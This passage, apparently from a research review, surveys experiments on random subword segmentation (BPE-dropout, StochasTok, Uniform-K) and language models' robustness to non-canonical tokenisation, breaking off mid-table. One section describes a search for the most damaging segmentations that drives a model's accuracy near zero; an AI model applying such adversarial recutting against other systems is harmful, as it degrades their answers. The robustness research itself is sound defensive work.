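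Part of the benefit may have little to do with segmentation. Wang and colleagues found that the consistency loss helped most on examples where the model was uncertain, and that it moved predictions towards the average of two separately trained models. Other regularisers are known to have both effects. Training a model to make consistent predictions on two noisy passes over the same segmentation would show how much of the gain depends on varying the segmentation.

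### Random segmentation in pretraining

If the mismatch between pretraining and fine-tuning causes harm, random segmentation in both stages should remove it. In *HerBERT*, Mroczkowski, Rybak and colleagues (2021) had already pretrained a Polish model with BPE-dropout at p = 0.1. In four comparisons, the average score on a set of Polish tasks changed by between −0.03 and +0.30 points, and no change was statistically significant. The smaller body of pretraining text had about 1.7 billion tokens.

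Visser, Grobler and Dunaiski (2026), in *Pretraining Language Models with Subword Regularization*, asked whether the result would differ with much less text. They trained BERT-base models from scratch on one of three amounts:

- 100 megabytes in one language
- 1 gigabyte in one language, or roughly 220 million tokens
- 1 gigabyte of English plus 100 megabytes of another language

The main comparisons use English, German, Spanish and French, with some tests in Kiswahili and isiXhosa. Each model has a BPE vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. Models trained on the smallest datasets ran for 500,000 steps, and the others ran for a million. Visser and colleagues compared models with dropout in neither stage, in one stage only and in both, using p = 0.05 in pretraining and p = 0.1 in fine-tuning. They repeated each fine-tuning run ten times.

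The models performed three kinds of task. In XNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The XNLI scores below come from fine-tuning on a tenth of the dataset's roughly 393,000 examples. In PAWS-X, the model decides whether two very similarly worded sentences are paraphrases. In named-entity recognition, it marks the names in a text. The table averages the published scores over the languages tested.

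| Task and pretraining text | No dropout | Fine-tuning only | Pretraining only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI, 100 MB | 57.4 | 58.2 | 58.7 | 60.3 |
| XNLI, two languages | 66.7 | 67.6 | 67.2 | 68.3 |
| XNLI, 1 GB | 69.5 | 70.4 | 69.9 | 70.8 |
| PAWS-X, 100 MB | 79.2 | 79.1 | 80.1 | 81.3 |
| PAWS-X, two languages | 86.2 | 86.7 | 86.3 | 87.0 |
| PAWS-X, 1 GB | 88.0 | 88.3 | 88.1 | 88.6 |
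| Names, 100 MB | 83.9 | 83.9 | 84.8 | 84.8 |
| Names, two languages | 86.6 | 86.6 | 86.6 | 86.7 |
| Names, 1 GB | 85.4 | 85.5 | 85.6 | 85.6 |

Dropout in both stages gives the best average, or ties for it, in every row. With 100 megabytes of text it adds 2.9 points on XNLI and 2.1 on PAWS-X, but with a gigabyte it adds only 1.3 and 0.5. With 100 megabytes, the score for marking names also rises in the low-resource African languages, from 89.9 to 91.0 in Kiswahili and from 85.5 to 86.2 in isiXhosa. The gains shrink with more text, much as they do in translation, which may explain why Mroczkowski and colleagues, who used more text, found no effect. Their experiment also differed in other ways, such as training for a much shorter time and, in three of the four comparisons, starting from XLM-R's weights.

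The averages hide several failures, most of them on PAWS-X:

- In German with 100 megabytes, dropout in both stages lowered accuracy from 79.0% to 77.5%, and dropout in pretraining alone lowered it to 75.8%.
- In French with a gigabyte, dropout in both stages lowered accuracy from 87.8% to 86.5%.
- In French with 100 megabytes, dropout in fine-tuning alone lowered accuracy from 77.1% to 74.9%, although dropout in both stages raised it to 80.9%.

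Dropout in fine-tuning alone lowered PAWS-X accuracy in six of eleven comparisons, but on XNLI it raised accuracy in ten of eleven. Visser and colleagues suggest that the amount of fine-tuning data explains the difference. PAWS-X has about 49,000 examples per language, many of them variations on the same sentences, so a model has little chance to adapt to new segmentations. When they cut PAWS-X to a tenth of its size, dropout in fine-tuning alone did worse than no dropout, and dropout in both stages did best by a wide margin.

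Dropout in fine-tuning appears to have no effect on the results for names, but it may not have been applied in some of the runs. For the English model pretrained on 100 megabytes without dropout, the mean and standard deviation over ten runs are identical to four decimal places with and without dropout in fine-tuning. The same is true of several other models. Random changes to the training text should alter at least the last digits.

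The ten repetitions also vary only the fine-tuning, so they do not show how much the scores would change if Visser and colleagues repeated the pretraining with a different random start. Differences of a point in one language, in either direction, could come from chance in pretraining. The consistent gains with 100 megabytes of text are more convincing. All of these scores come from the ordinary test sets, so they are evidence of better generalisation from little data, not of robustness to errors or to different tokenisations of the same text.

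Visser and colleagues also examined whether random cuts might help by sometimes falling between meaningful parts of a word, as in `start|ed`. They drew 2,000 segmentations of each word and compared the cuts with a database of word structure. On average, BPE-dropout matched the database only slightly better than plain BPE. Some segmentations matched much better, but many of these came up in fewer than 5% of draws, which may be too rarely for a model to learn from them in fine-tuning alone.

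They then replaced a quarter of the suitable words in the fine-tuning text with segmentations that matched the database. Models pretrained without dropout improved by 0.4% on PAWS-X and 0.6% on XNLI, relative to their earlier scores. Models pretrained with dropout improved by only 0.1% on each. Pretraining with dropout may have already taught the models some of these word parts, which would explain the smaller improvement. But the improvements are about as large as the variation between fine-tuning runs, and three of the four English scores fell, so the experiment only weakly supports that explanation.

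## Training experiments on generative language models

A generative language model predicts one token after another, so random segmentation affects both its input and the tokens it learns to predict. In the translation and classification experiments, the trained models were tested mostly on canonically segmented text. Researchers have also tested generative models on non-canonical segmentations, which gives more direct evidence about robustness to segmentation.

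### Learning the letters inside tokens

A language model receives each token as its number in a list. GPT-4o's tokeniser stores "book" as 3092 and "cook" as 171691, and these numbers don't show that the words share three letters. Sims and colleagues designed StochasTok to expose models to this kind of structure within words. If the training text sometimes contains `b|ook` and `c|ook`, the model can learn that the two words end the same way.

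Three models with 50 million parameters were pretrained on web text, one each with canonical segmentation, StochasTok (α = 0.1) and BPE-dropout (p = 0.1). These models, and one with no pretraining, were then fine-tuned on LangGame, a set of multiple-choice questions about the letters in common English words. A typical question asks which of "cost", "lead", "south" and "sun" ends with "ad". Fine-tuning and testing both used canonical segmentation, so the scores measure how well a model knows the spelling of its tokens, not its robustness to other segmentations.

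The StochasTok model quickly reached near-perfect accuracy. The models with canonical pretraining or no pretraining never reached a high score, and the BPE-dropout model came in between. Sims and colleagues found a similar advantage for StochasTok on CUTE, a set of tasks such as spelling out a word or deleting a letter from it. Any α between 0.01 and 0.2 worked well. The StochasTok model was also almost perfect on questions about word fragments of lengths not included in fine-tuning, while the canonical model did noticeably worse on these than on the lengths that were included.

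The comparison with BPE-dropout is less informative than it looks, because the two methods can add different numbers of tokens at the same setting. In the phrase that Steger and colleagues segmented with the Llama 3 tokeniser, BPE-dropout at p = 0.1 added about 4% more tokens, whereas StochasTok at α = 0.1 would add up to 10%. GPT-2's tokeniser, which Sims and colleagues used, may behave differently. Sims and colleagues showed that StochasTok beats BPE-dropout when both use their default settings. To show that splitting finished tokens is the better method, they would have to match the number of tokens each method adds.

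Models can also gain this benefit after canonical pretraining. Sims and colleagues took the model pretrained canonically for 30,000 steps and trained it for another 2,000 with StochasTok. After fine-tuning, it answered the letter questions almost perfectly, while a control model with 2,000 more canonical steps did not. In GPT-2, 7,000 extra steps with StochasTok also raised accuracy substantially, while 7,000 canonical steps had no effect. A developer could therefore add this knowledge of spelling to an existing model with a small fraction of the compute used for the original training.

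### Addition and recut prompts

Numbers pose the same difficulty as words, since a token for "687" does not show its digits. Sims and colleagues trained small models on sums of numbers up to 1,000, with the digits of each answer reversed so that the model writes the units first. For example, 328 + 869 = 1197 appears as "328+869=7911". They trained one model on each of four segmentations (canonical, BPE-dropout, StochasTok and single characters) and tested every model on all four.

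The single-character model was almost perfect on single characters and scored close to zero on the other three segmentations. The canonical and BPE-dropout models improved slowly even on their own segmentations, as if they were memorising the sums one by one. The StochasTok model soon solved nearly all the sums under all four segmentations.

This is good evidence of robustness to segmentation, although Sims and colleagues overstate it when they describe the other three segmentations as unseen in training. At α = 0.1, StochasTok leaves roughly nine tokens in ten whole, so training must have included many sums in canonical form. Sums split entirely into single digits would have been much rarer, so the model's success on those is more impressive.

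They also gave their general models several segmentations of the same prompt and compared each model's continuations. For "The chef sighed and put the", the StochasTok model continued with "dish on the table" for five of six segmentations. The canonical model did so for only one, and its other continuations included "knife in his mouth" and "au, and then he turned". The StochasTok model's consistent continuations were not always good, however. Asked to continue a sentence about a scientist searching for something with a microscope, it wrote "the most common and most common" for five of six segmentations.

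The model's internal states were also more consistent. Sims and colleagues found that the StochasTok model brought different segmentations of a word closer together from layer to layer. They divided the distance between segmentations by the average distance between different words, so a general shrinking of all distances cannot explain the result.

### What random pretraining costs

StochasTok splits the training text into more tokens, so a fixed number of training tokens covers less of it, up to 9% less at α = 0.1 and up to a third less at α = 0.5. Sims and colleagues still found no loss of accuracy on standard language tests at α = 0.1. Steger and colleagues trained the same kind of model on the same collection of web text at α = 0.5, where the loss is clear. The table shows perplexity, where lower is better.

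| Pretraining | Canonical text | Text split at α = 0.1 | Text split at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 29.77 | 98.08 | 474.72 |
| StochasTok, α = 0.5 | 53.06 | 43.89 | 30.28 |

One extra split for every ten tokens triples the canonical model's perplexity. The StochasTok model predicts split text far better than the canonical model does, but its perplexity on canonical text is 78% higher.

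Much of that increase comes from how the model is scored. At α = 0.5, StochasTok leaves a token whole about two-thirds of the time. A model that has learned this perfectly assigns about a third of the probability to split versions of the token, which alone would multiply canonical perplexity by up to 1.5, to about 45. The remaining increase, from 45 to 53, is probably a real loss of predictive ability, since the model was trained on less text and had to learn many more token sequences.

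Perplexities in the table are comparable only within a column, because perplexity is an average per token and split text has more tokens. The last piece of a split word is often easy to guess, which lowers the average. The StochasTok model's lower perplexity on split text in the second row therefore doesn't show that it predicts split text better than canonical text. If text split at α = 0.5 has 1.5 times as many tokens, a perplexity of 30.28 per token is equivalent to about 167 per original token.

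The multiple-choice scores of the same two models follow a similar pattern.

| Test | Random guessing | Canonical text: canonical model | Canonical text: StochasTok model | Split text: canonical model | Split text: StochasTok model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 25% | 37.8% | 33.0% | 27.2% | 31.2% |
| BLiMP (grammar) | 50% | 84.8% | 83.0% | 69.0% | 80.4% |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 50% | 66.0% | 61.0% | 49.0% | 59.0% |
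| HellaSwag (likely continuations) | 25% | 31.6% | 29.6% | 27.4% | 30.6% |

The grammar test, BLiMP, is the most informative, because models this small are not far above chance on the others. Pretraining with random tokenisation lowers the BLiMP score by 1.8 points on canonical text and raises it by 11.4 on split text. Steger and colleagues point out that the test scores canonically segmented answers, which puts a model that has learned to produce split words at a disadvantage. Fine-tuning can avoid this problem by splitting only the question.

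They also tested both models on TokSuite, a collection of questions with unusual spellings, typing errors and other features that affect tokenisation. With canonical segmentation, the StochasTok model scored slightly lower overall, at 36.2% against 37.5%. It did better on keyboard errors (41.5% against 29.3%) and old-fashioned spelling (50.0% against 35.0%), but worse on contractions (41.5% against 58.5%) and abbreviations (27.0% against 37.8%). These groups appear to be small; the keyboard error scores, for example, match 17 and 12 correct answers out of 41. The TokSuite results therefore give little support to the idea that random pretraining makes a generative model more robust to misspelling, and Sims and colleagues leave that question to future work.

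### Fine-tuning on cut questions

Pretraining with StochasTok makes models only mildly more robust if fine-tuning uses canonical tokenisation alone. When Steger and colleagues trained small models this way on LangGame, the models stayed more accurate than those with canonical pretraining, but their accuracy still fell as the test questions were split into more tokens. Using StochasTok in fine-tuning as well made the models much more robust and did not reduce their accuracy on canonically tokenised questions.

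Fine-tuning on random segmentations also works for a model pretrained only on canonical segmentations. Steger and colleagues fine-tuned their one-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 LangGame questions, with ten random segmentations of each. The table shows the change in the model's accuracy, in percentage points, when the test questions changed from canonical segmentation to segmentations drawn uniformly at random. For Uniform-K, α denotes the matching amount of splitting.

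| Fine-tuning | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| StochasTok | −11.7 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| StochasTok-Uni | −8.8 | −0.1 | +1.4 |
| Uniform-K | −4.8 | −0.6 | +2.8 |

After canonical fine-tuning, the loss was 29.8 points. Random fine-tuning at α = 0.5 almost eliminated it, whichever method supplied the segmentations. Accuracy on canonical questions stayed between 93.6% and 96.2% in all nine cases, compared with 94.0% after canonical fine-tuning. With 500 test questions, differences of one or two points could easily be due to chance.

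The choice of method matters more at α = 0.1, where Uniform-K loses less than half as much as StochasTok. However, the test favours Uniform-K because the test draws segmentations uniformly from the whole question, as Uniform-K does in training, except that Uniform-K limits the number of cuts. StochasTok cannot produce many of the test segmentations because it never moves a canonical boundary.

Some models did better on cut questions than on canonical ones, probably because the questions are about letters and cutting a word exposes them. A model that receives "energy" as `e|n|er|g|y` depends less on having learned how the word is spelled. Cutting doesn't help in this way with questions about history or medicine, so losses on other subjects may be larger than the near-zero losses in the table.

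Steger and colleagues found the same general pattern in GPT-2 XL, a Gemma model with about one billion parameters and a Qwen model with 0.6 billion. Gemma's vocabulary has 262,000 tokens, about five times as many as GPT-2's, so the benefit does not seem to depend on a particular vocabulary size.

They also tried BPE-dropout in fine-tuning, with the Llama and Qwen models. It made both models more robust to random cuts, and to damaging cuts found by a search, than canonical fine-tuning did. The methods that sample more uniformly did about as well or better, although the experiments did not match the amount of cutting across methods. BPE-dropout's weaker results in the experiments by Sims and colleagues may be partly due to how few cuts it makes at p = 0.1.

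Steger and colleagues recommend that developers generally fine-tune with stochastic tokenisation. Their experiments support this only for models with one narrow task, because each fine-tuned model was tested on the same kinds of questions it was trained on. It remains unclear whether training on randomly segmented spelling questions would help a model answer randomly segmented science questions, or what effect random segmentation would have in the much broader fine-tuning that turns a language model into a chat assistant.

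### Cut examples in the prompt

A user can also leave the model unchanged and put solved examples in the prompt before the final question. Steger and colleagues tested whether randomly segmenting the examples helps a model answer a randomly segmented question. They gave an eight-billion-parameter Llama model ten examples, segmented either canonically or with StochasTok at α = 1. The canonical columns show accuracy when the final question was segmented canonically, and the random columns show accuracy when its segmentation was drawn uniformly at random.

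| Test | Canonical examples: canonical question | Canonical examples: random question | Cut examples: canonical question | Cut examples: random question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGame | 83.9% | 70.3% | 87.7% | 81.8% |
| ARC-E | 78.1% | 71.3% | 77.4% | 74.0% |
| COPA | 92.0% | 84.6% | 91.3% | 87.0% |
| CSQA (common sense) | 68.3% | 63.0% | 67.1% | 63.9% |
| HellaSwag | 54.8% | 50.2% | 54.4% | 50.9% |
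| PIQA (physical tasks) | 81.4% | 79.5% | 81.9% | 80.0% |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 52.4% | 45.1% | 53.8% | 47.5% |

Replacing canonical examples with non-canonically segmented ones reduces the loss from 13.6 points to 5.9 on LangGame, and from an average of 5.6 points to 3.8 on the six general tests. The other non-canonical segmentation methods gave similar results. A small effect is not surprising, because ten examples with one segmentation each expose the model to far fewer segmentations than fine-tuning does.

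In the table, random cuts lowered the same model's accuracy more than twice as much on LangGame's letter questions as on the average general test, even though cutting exposes the letters. The 29.8-point loss after canonical fine-tuning is therefore a poor guide to how much random cuts would harm a model in ordinary use.

### The most damaging segmentation

When Steger and colleagues searched for the most damaging segmentation of each LangGame question, the accuracy of the Llama model fine-tuned on canonical segmentations fell from 94% to 6.1%. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so the search found segmentations that led the model to a wrong answer rather than just reducing it to guessing. After fine-tuning with Uniform-K, accuracy under the search was 69.6%.

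This is a large improvement, and the strongest evidence so far that random segmentation in training helps in the worst case. However, an attacker who controls the token sequence could still change the answer from right to wrong on about a quarter of the questions, and a better search might find more.

Results for the 50-million-parameter models on CUTE help separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning. Steger and colleagues ran the search twice, once from the canonical segmentation and once from a random one. Uniform-K in the table uses the amount of cutting that corresponds to α = 1.

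| Pretraining | Fine-tuning | No search | Search from canonical | Search from random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical | Canonical | 62% | 7% | 2% |
| StochasTok, α = 0.1 | Canonical | 73% | 27% | 9% |
| StochasTok, α = 0.5 | Canonical | 79% | 21% | 9% |
| Canonical | Uniform-K | 74% | 43% | 38% |
| StochasTok, α = 0.1 | Uniform-K | 82% | 62% | 58% |
| StochasTok, α = 0.5 | Uniform-K | 86% | 71% | 67% |

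Random pretraining alone appears to give some worst-case protection, since accuracy under the first search rises from 7% to 27%. Most of that protection disappears when the search starts from a random segmentation. The models with random fine-tuning lose only four or five percentage points from the same change.

Random segmentation works best when used in both pretraining and fine-tuning. Visser and colleagues found the same for BERT models, although they measured ordinary accuracy, not robustness to text segmented in different ways. In these experiments, using it only in fine-tuning improves worst-case robustness more than using it only in pretraining, and takes far less compute.

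Cut examples in the prompt raised accuracy more under the search than on random cuts. With five canonical examples, the eight-billion-parameter Llama model scored 83.8% on canonical LangGame questions and 18.8% under the search. With five StochasTok examples, it scored 89.2% and 50.4%. Accuracy under the search more than doubled without any training, but the model still lost almost 39 points, which may be why Steger and colleagues call this mild robustness. They report this test only for letter questions, where cut examples also help most with random cuts.

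### Uniform sampling or wider support

Steger and colleagues designed StochasTok-Uni and Uniform-K to correct StochasTok's sampling bias and the gaps in its support. They conclude that uniform sampling often works better and gives stronger worst-case robustness. On a web page summarising the work, *Stochastic Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to both greater uniformity and wider support. But each new method changes both properties at once, so a better score for either method does not show which property is responsible.

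An experiment in the paper's appendix separates them using two further methods. The first adds three-way splits to StochasTok's usual two-way splits, so it can produce segmentations such as `re|vol|ution` but still favours some over others. The second restricts StochasTok-Uni to the segmentations that ordinary StochasTok can reach, which makes the sampling more uniform without widening the support. Steger and colleagues fine-tuned ten Llama models with these methods and the original two at various values of α, and ran three versions of the search.

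All the methods did equally well in the easiest version of the search, which started from the canonical segmentation and covered only nearby alternatives. When the search started from a random segmentation or covered more distant alternatives at each step, the methods with wider support were more robust. Sampling more uniformly from the same support made no significant difference. The results on CUTE show the same pattern, with smaller differences.

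The appendix therefore contradicts the claim that uniformity drives the improvement. The result is consistent with the training objective, which depends only on segmentations within the support. The rarer segmentations within it still have some influence, which may be enough to produce the improvement.

The CUTE results suggest that how much the text is split matters more than either property. The table shows the accuracy of models with canonical pretraining under the search that starts from the canonical segmentation.

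| Fine-tuning | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| StochasTok | 14% | 31% | 39% |
| StochasTok-Uni | 14% | 32% | 38% |
| Uniform-K | 11% | 32% | 43% |

Raising α from 0.1 to 1 adds at least 24 points with each method, while the largest difference between methods at the same α is five points. Uniform-K scores highest at α = 1 and lowest at α = 0.1, and the methods rank in the same order for the models pretrained with StochasTok. Unrestricted uniform sampling, which can return any segmentation and makes the most cuts, scores 40%, slightly below Uniform-K at α = 1. A developer who already uses StochasTok would probably gain more by raising α than by switching to a more complicated method.

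Uniform-K's lead at α = 1 could come from moving canonical boundaries or from distributing cuts differently among tokens. The appendix experiment does not include Uniform-K, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations. Testing a version of Uniform-K that keeps canonical boundaries would help to do so.

### Larger models and other tasks

The models that Sims and colleagues and Steger and colleagues trained are small by current standards; the largest have between one and two billion parameters. The eight-billion-parameter model was not trained, only given examples in its prompt. Larger models may already encode more about how their tokens are spelled, in which case they would learn less from random segmentation. The training text and test questions were mainly or entirely in English.

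The tasks are also narrow, and none of them measures refusal. In the multiple-choice tests, a model only has to give the right answer a higher probability than the alternatives, so it can pass even if it cannot write a coherent reply to a retokenised prompt. The prompt continuations that Sims and colleagues printed are the only direct evidence on free writing, and they are too few to measure an effect.

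DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has used a limited form of random segmentation in much larger models. The tokeniser of its DeepSeek-V3 model, which has 671 billion parameters, includes tokens that combine punctuation with line breaks, such as a full stop followed by a new line. A prompt that ends with the full stop alone therefore ends inside a token, which may mislead the model. To reduce this problem, DeepSeek split a proportion of the combined tokens at random during training (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). It kept the technique for its next generation of models, pretrained on more than 32 trillion tokens (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026).

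DeepSeek's use of random token splitting in DeepSeek-V3 shows that the technique is practical at this scale, but its benefit is unknown. The developers published ablations, which compare matching models trained with and without a feature, for predicting several tokens at once and for a method of balancing work between parts of the model, but not for random splitting.

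## Tests of models trained on one segmentation only

Random segmentation makes training sequences longer and can lower accuracy on ordinary text. Developers have little reason to accept these drawbacks if models trained only on canonical segmentations can already handle other segmentations. Several teams have tested this on instruction-tuned models, which developers train further after pretraining so that they answer requests. In English, some of these models lose very little ability when their prompts are segmented differently, while others lose most of it.

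### Twenty English benchmarks

Zheng and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks. They segmented the prompts in three ways: canonically, into single characters, and by drawing uniformly from all segmentations finer than the canonical one. The table shows retention, the score on resegmented prompts as a percentage of the score on canonical prompts, averaged over benchmarks.

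| Model | Random: all tests | Random: multiple choice | Random: short answer | Characters: all tests | Characters: multiple choice | Characters: short answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 92.4% | 94.6% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 92.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 85.6% | 90.3% | 79.4% | 76.8% | 82.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 71.2% | 75.4% | 62.0% | 59.2% | 65.4% |

The three models rank in the same order for robustness as for accuracy on canonical prompts, so Zheng and colleagues suggest that stronger models are generally more robust. Losses differ widely between tests, which the averages don't show. With random segmentations, Qwen loses 2.2 points on the school science questions of ARC-E but 16.8 on Winograd, where a model has to work out what a pronoun refers to. OLMo loses 37.0 points on ARC-E.

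Retention also overstates a model's robustness on multiple-choice tests, because guessing earns some points. When Zheng and colleagues split the ARC-E questions into single characters, OLMo's accuracy fell from 85.4% to 36.4%, a retention of 43%. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so OLMo's lead over guessing fell from 60.4 points to 11.4, which is 19% of the original lead.

Zheng and colleagues used BPE-dropout to test whether models perform worse when prompts are cut more finely. They resegmented the prompts with dropout probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9 and grouped them by length relative to the canonical segmentation. If `low` is canonically one token, for example, `l|ow` has a length ratio of 2 and `l|o|w` has a ratio of 3. Average retention fell as the ratio rose, and a rank correlation test (Kendall's τ) gave a p-value of 0.003. Finer cuts both lengthen a prompt and replace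 more of its familiar tokens, and this test does not separate the two effects.

### Recognising a word and writing fluently

To find the stage of training at which robustness appears, the same team compared successive versions of OLMo 2 and of Tülu 3, which is built on Llama 3.1. These were the base model, which has only been pretrained, the model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example requests and responses, and later versions trained on preferences between responses. Each version answered general requests split into single characters.

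The base models mostly produced garbled text. One replied to a request for a recipe with "I aam glade tio hear". At most 31.7% of the words in the base models' answers were among the 10,000 most common English words. Most of the improvement came with supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama base model, changing one aspect of the training at a time to find out which part of SFT matters. The spelling score is the share of common English words in the answers to character-level prompts.

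| Training | Spelling score | Fluent answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 0.786 | Yes |
| Model also learns to predict the instruction | Not stated | Yes |
| Plain "Question" and "Answer" labels instead of the chat template | Not stated | Yes |
| No template: response follows instruction directly | 0.070 | No |
| Chat template, but each "instruction" is the start of the response | 0.181 | No |

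A chat template is fixed text that marks where the user's turn ends and the model's turn begins. The results suggest that a model needs both a marked boundary and training examples where the text after the boundary answers the text before it. Labels in the prompt are not enough without this training, since the base models in the earlier comparison received "Question" and "Answer" labels and still wrote nonsense. The ablations cover only one small model, one training set and character-level prompts.

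Zheng and colleagues explain the difference by how each model treats text that looks misspelled. A base model continues a text in the same style, so it adds more misspellings. An instruction-tuned model has learned to answer in normal prose however the user writes. They checked this explanation with two tests on Llama-3.1-8B, using 500 English words split into characters:

- Asked to repeat a word and correct any typing errors, the base model succeeded 90.8% of the time and the instruction-tuned model 92.0%.
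- Asked which of two words was misspelled, a real misspelling such as "farme" or the correct word "farmer" split into characters, the base model was right 48.2% of the time and the instruction-tuned model 55.8%. Guessing would score 50%.

The first test is good evidence that both models recognise the words, but the second is harder to interpret. A model guessing on 500 questions would reach 55.8% only about once in 200 attempts, so the instruction-tuned model can probably tell the two apart slightly better than chance. A control with both words in canonical form would show whether the base model can do the task at all.

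Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, provide further evidence that recognition comes from pretraining. They gave OLMo-2-7B a Wikipedia passage twice, first with a random segmentation and then with the canonical one, along with a note that the two texts were identical. They measured how well the model predicted the second copy. Without the first copy, the average loss was about 2.5 nats per token, which corresponds to a typical probability of 8% for the correct token. With it, the loss was about 0.06, or a probability of 94%.

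The model here predicts canonical text, unlike in Cao and Rimell's experiment with repeated words, so a low loss shows that it could read the recut copy. Jain and colleagues repeated the test on checkpoints saved during pretraining. The loss without a first copy soon stopped falling, but the loss with a recut copy kept falling, so the ability to read recut text develops gradually and before any instruction tuning.

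Their measurements of internal states are less clear. They compared the model's states at the end of canonical and recut versions of a programming prompt. Over pretraining, the average difference shrank in every plotted layer except the last, where it grew. The last layer differs from the one before only by a normalisation step, which rescales the state. Differences before that step depend partly on the states' size, so the shrinking does not by itself show that the states became more alike.

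### Rebuilding words from characters

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, examined how a model reads text split into single characters. At every layer and position, they listed the five vocabulary tokens whose embeddings best matched the model's internal state. If `low` appeared in one of these lists after the model received `l|o|w`, they counted the token as recovered. In the best layer, three models recovered between 51% and 97% of the original tokens.

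The researchers then tested whether the models use the recovered tokens. At the positions of `l`, `o` and `w`, for example, they removed the part of each state that points in the direction of `low`. Accuracy dropped sharply when the removal began in an early layer and very little when it began late. Some of this difference is expected, since a late start changes fewer layers. In a separate experiment, they stopped characters of the same original token from exchanging information through attention. Doing this in the early layers lowered both recovery and accuracy, which supports the idea that models assemble the word early and then process it much as usual.

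Recovery does not explain why some model families are more robust than others. On ARC-E, Llama-3.2-3B recovered 69.9% of tokens and lost 35.8 points of accuracy, while Qwen2.5-7B recovered only 53.8% and lost 2.3 points. Within a family, however, larger models recover more tokens in early layers and lose less accuracy. The table shows their ARC-E scores.

| Model | Canonical | Single characters | Loss in points |
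|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 89.6% | 65.1% | 24.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 92.3% | 85.6% | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6% | 93.3% | 2.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 87.0% | 53.3% | 33.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.8% | 93.3% | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.6% | 52.8% | 35.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 83.5% | 25.1% | 58.4 |

Mistral falls to the level of guessing, although it has as many parameters as the largest Qwen model in the table and does reasonably well on canonical questions.

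### Tasks that improve

If a model can process non-canonical segmentations, some may suit a task better than the canonical one. Zheng and colleagues built four tasks to test this on Llama-3.1-8B. They split the prompts into single characters for the first three tasks and regrouped the digits for the fourth.

| Task | Canonical | Other segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Count a letter in a word | 66.5% | 73.5% |
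| Write words whose initials form a given acronym | 49.7% | 57.4% |
| Choose the right description of a piece of code | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| Add or subtract ten-digit numbers | 36.5% | 70.2% |

Digit grouping explains the arithmetic result. Llama's tokeniser groups digits in threes from the left, so it splits 1000000 into `100|000|0`. The token `100` stands for a million here but for a thousand in `100|0`. Grouping from the right gives `1|000|000`. The last token then always holds the hundreds, tens and units, and the token before it holds the thousands, so the model can add two numbers group by group.

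Zheng and colleagues chose these tasks because they expected a different segmentation to help. CUTE, one of their 20 general benchmarks, also includes many questions about letters, but splitting its prompts into characters lowered the scores of all three models by 5.7 to 15.3 points. Splitting text into characters therefore helps with some spelling tasks but not others.

### Many segmentations of one problem

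Jain and colleagues asked how often at least one of several segmentations leads to a correct answer. For each problem, they drew 30 segmentations at each of five rates, from recutting 20% of the tokens to recutting all of them, and added the canonical one. The model wrote its most probable answer to each version. Their measure, pass@retok(k), is the chance that k of these answers, picked at random, include a correct one. If n is the number of answers and c the number of correct ones, this is

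1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 correct answers out of 10, the measure is 20% for k = 1 and 78% for k = 5.

Only the value at k = 1 measures average-case robustness. A perfectly robust model would give equivalent answers to every segmentation, so extra attempts would never help. The curve rises with k, which suggests that segmentation still changes the model's answers.

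OLMo-2-7B's curves rose on programming and mathematics problems but stayed below those for ordinary sampling, in which the model answers the canonical prompt several times with some randomness in its choice of words. The gap was widest on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Re-segmenting more of the prompt made failures more common.

Models solved a few problems only when the prompt was retokenised. Jain and colleagues tried 256 random segmentations for each of five HumanEval problems, and 20 of the 1,280 led to a correct program. Starting from these 20, they applied BPE merges one at a time and kept each merge if the program still passed its tests. This produced another 459 successful segmentations for three of the problems, but never the canonical one. Retokenised prompts are longer, however, and ordinary sampling solved more problems for the same number of prompt tokens.

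Jain and colleagues also compared recutting with typing errors, which they made by doubling letters or replacing them with their neighbours on the keyboard. Prompts with typing errors led to correct programs more often than recut prompts did. But the comparison is uneven, because they put errors only in the written description of each problem, altering one letter per selected token, and do not mention limiting recutting in the same way. Recutting can also break a token into many pieces.

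Performance on canonical and recut HumanEval prompts improved together over training, with a jump at SFT. This timing agrees with what Zheng and colleagues reported about when models become able to answer recut prompts. But canonical scores jumped too, so much of the improvement may come from greater skill at the task. Among other model families, Qwen3-8B had the smallest gap between recut prompts and ordinary sampling. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 had a much larger gap, so larger models are not always more robust.

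### Twenty-seven languages

English is a favourable case because tokenisers and training data contain so much of it. Zheng and colleagues also tested Qwen-2.5-7B on Chinese split into single characters, and it lost only 3.6 and 2.0 points on two tests. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) is a much broader study, covering 27 languages, six tasks and three instruction-tuned models. In it, Ghosh and Jyothi resegmented the whole prompt except the system prompt and special tokens. For random segmentation, they drew uniformly from all possible segmentations, including those that move canonical boundaries, and averaged the results of five draws.

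The table shows the percentage of the canonical score that each model lost, averaged over languages.

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B: random | Llama: characters | Qwen3-8B: random | Qwen: characters | Gemma-3-12B: random | Gemma: characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM (mathematics) | 27.5 | 48.7 | 19.9 | 21.9 | 7.9 | 17.6 |
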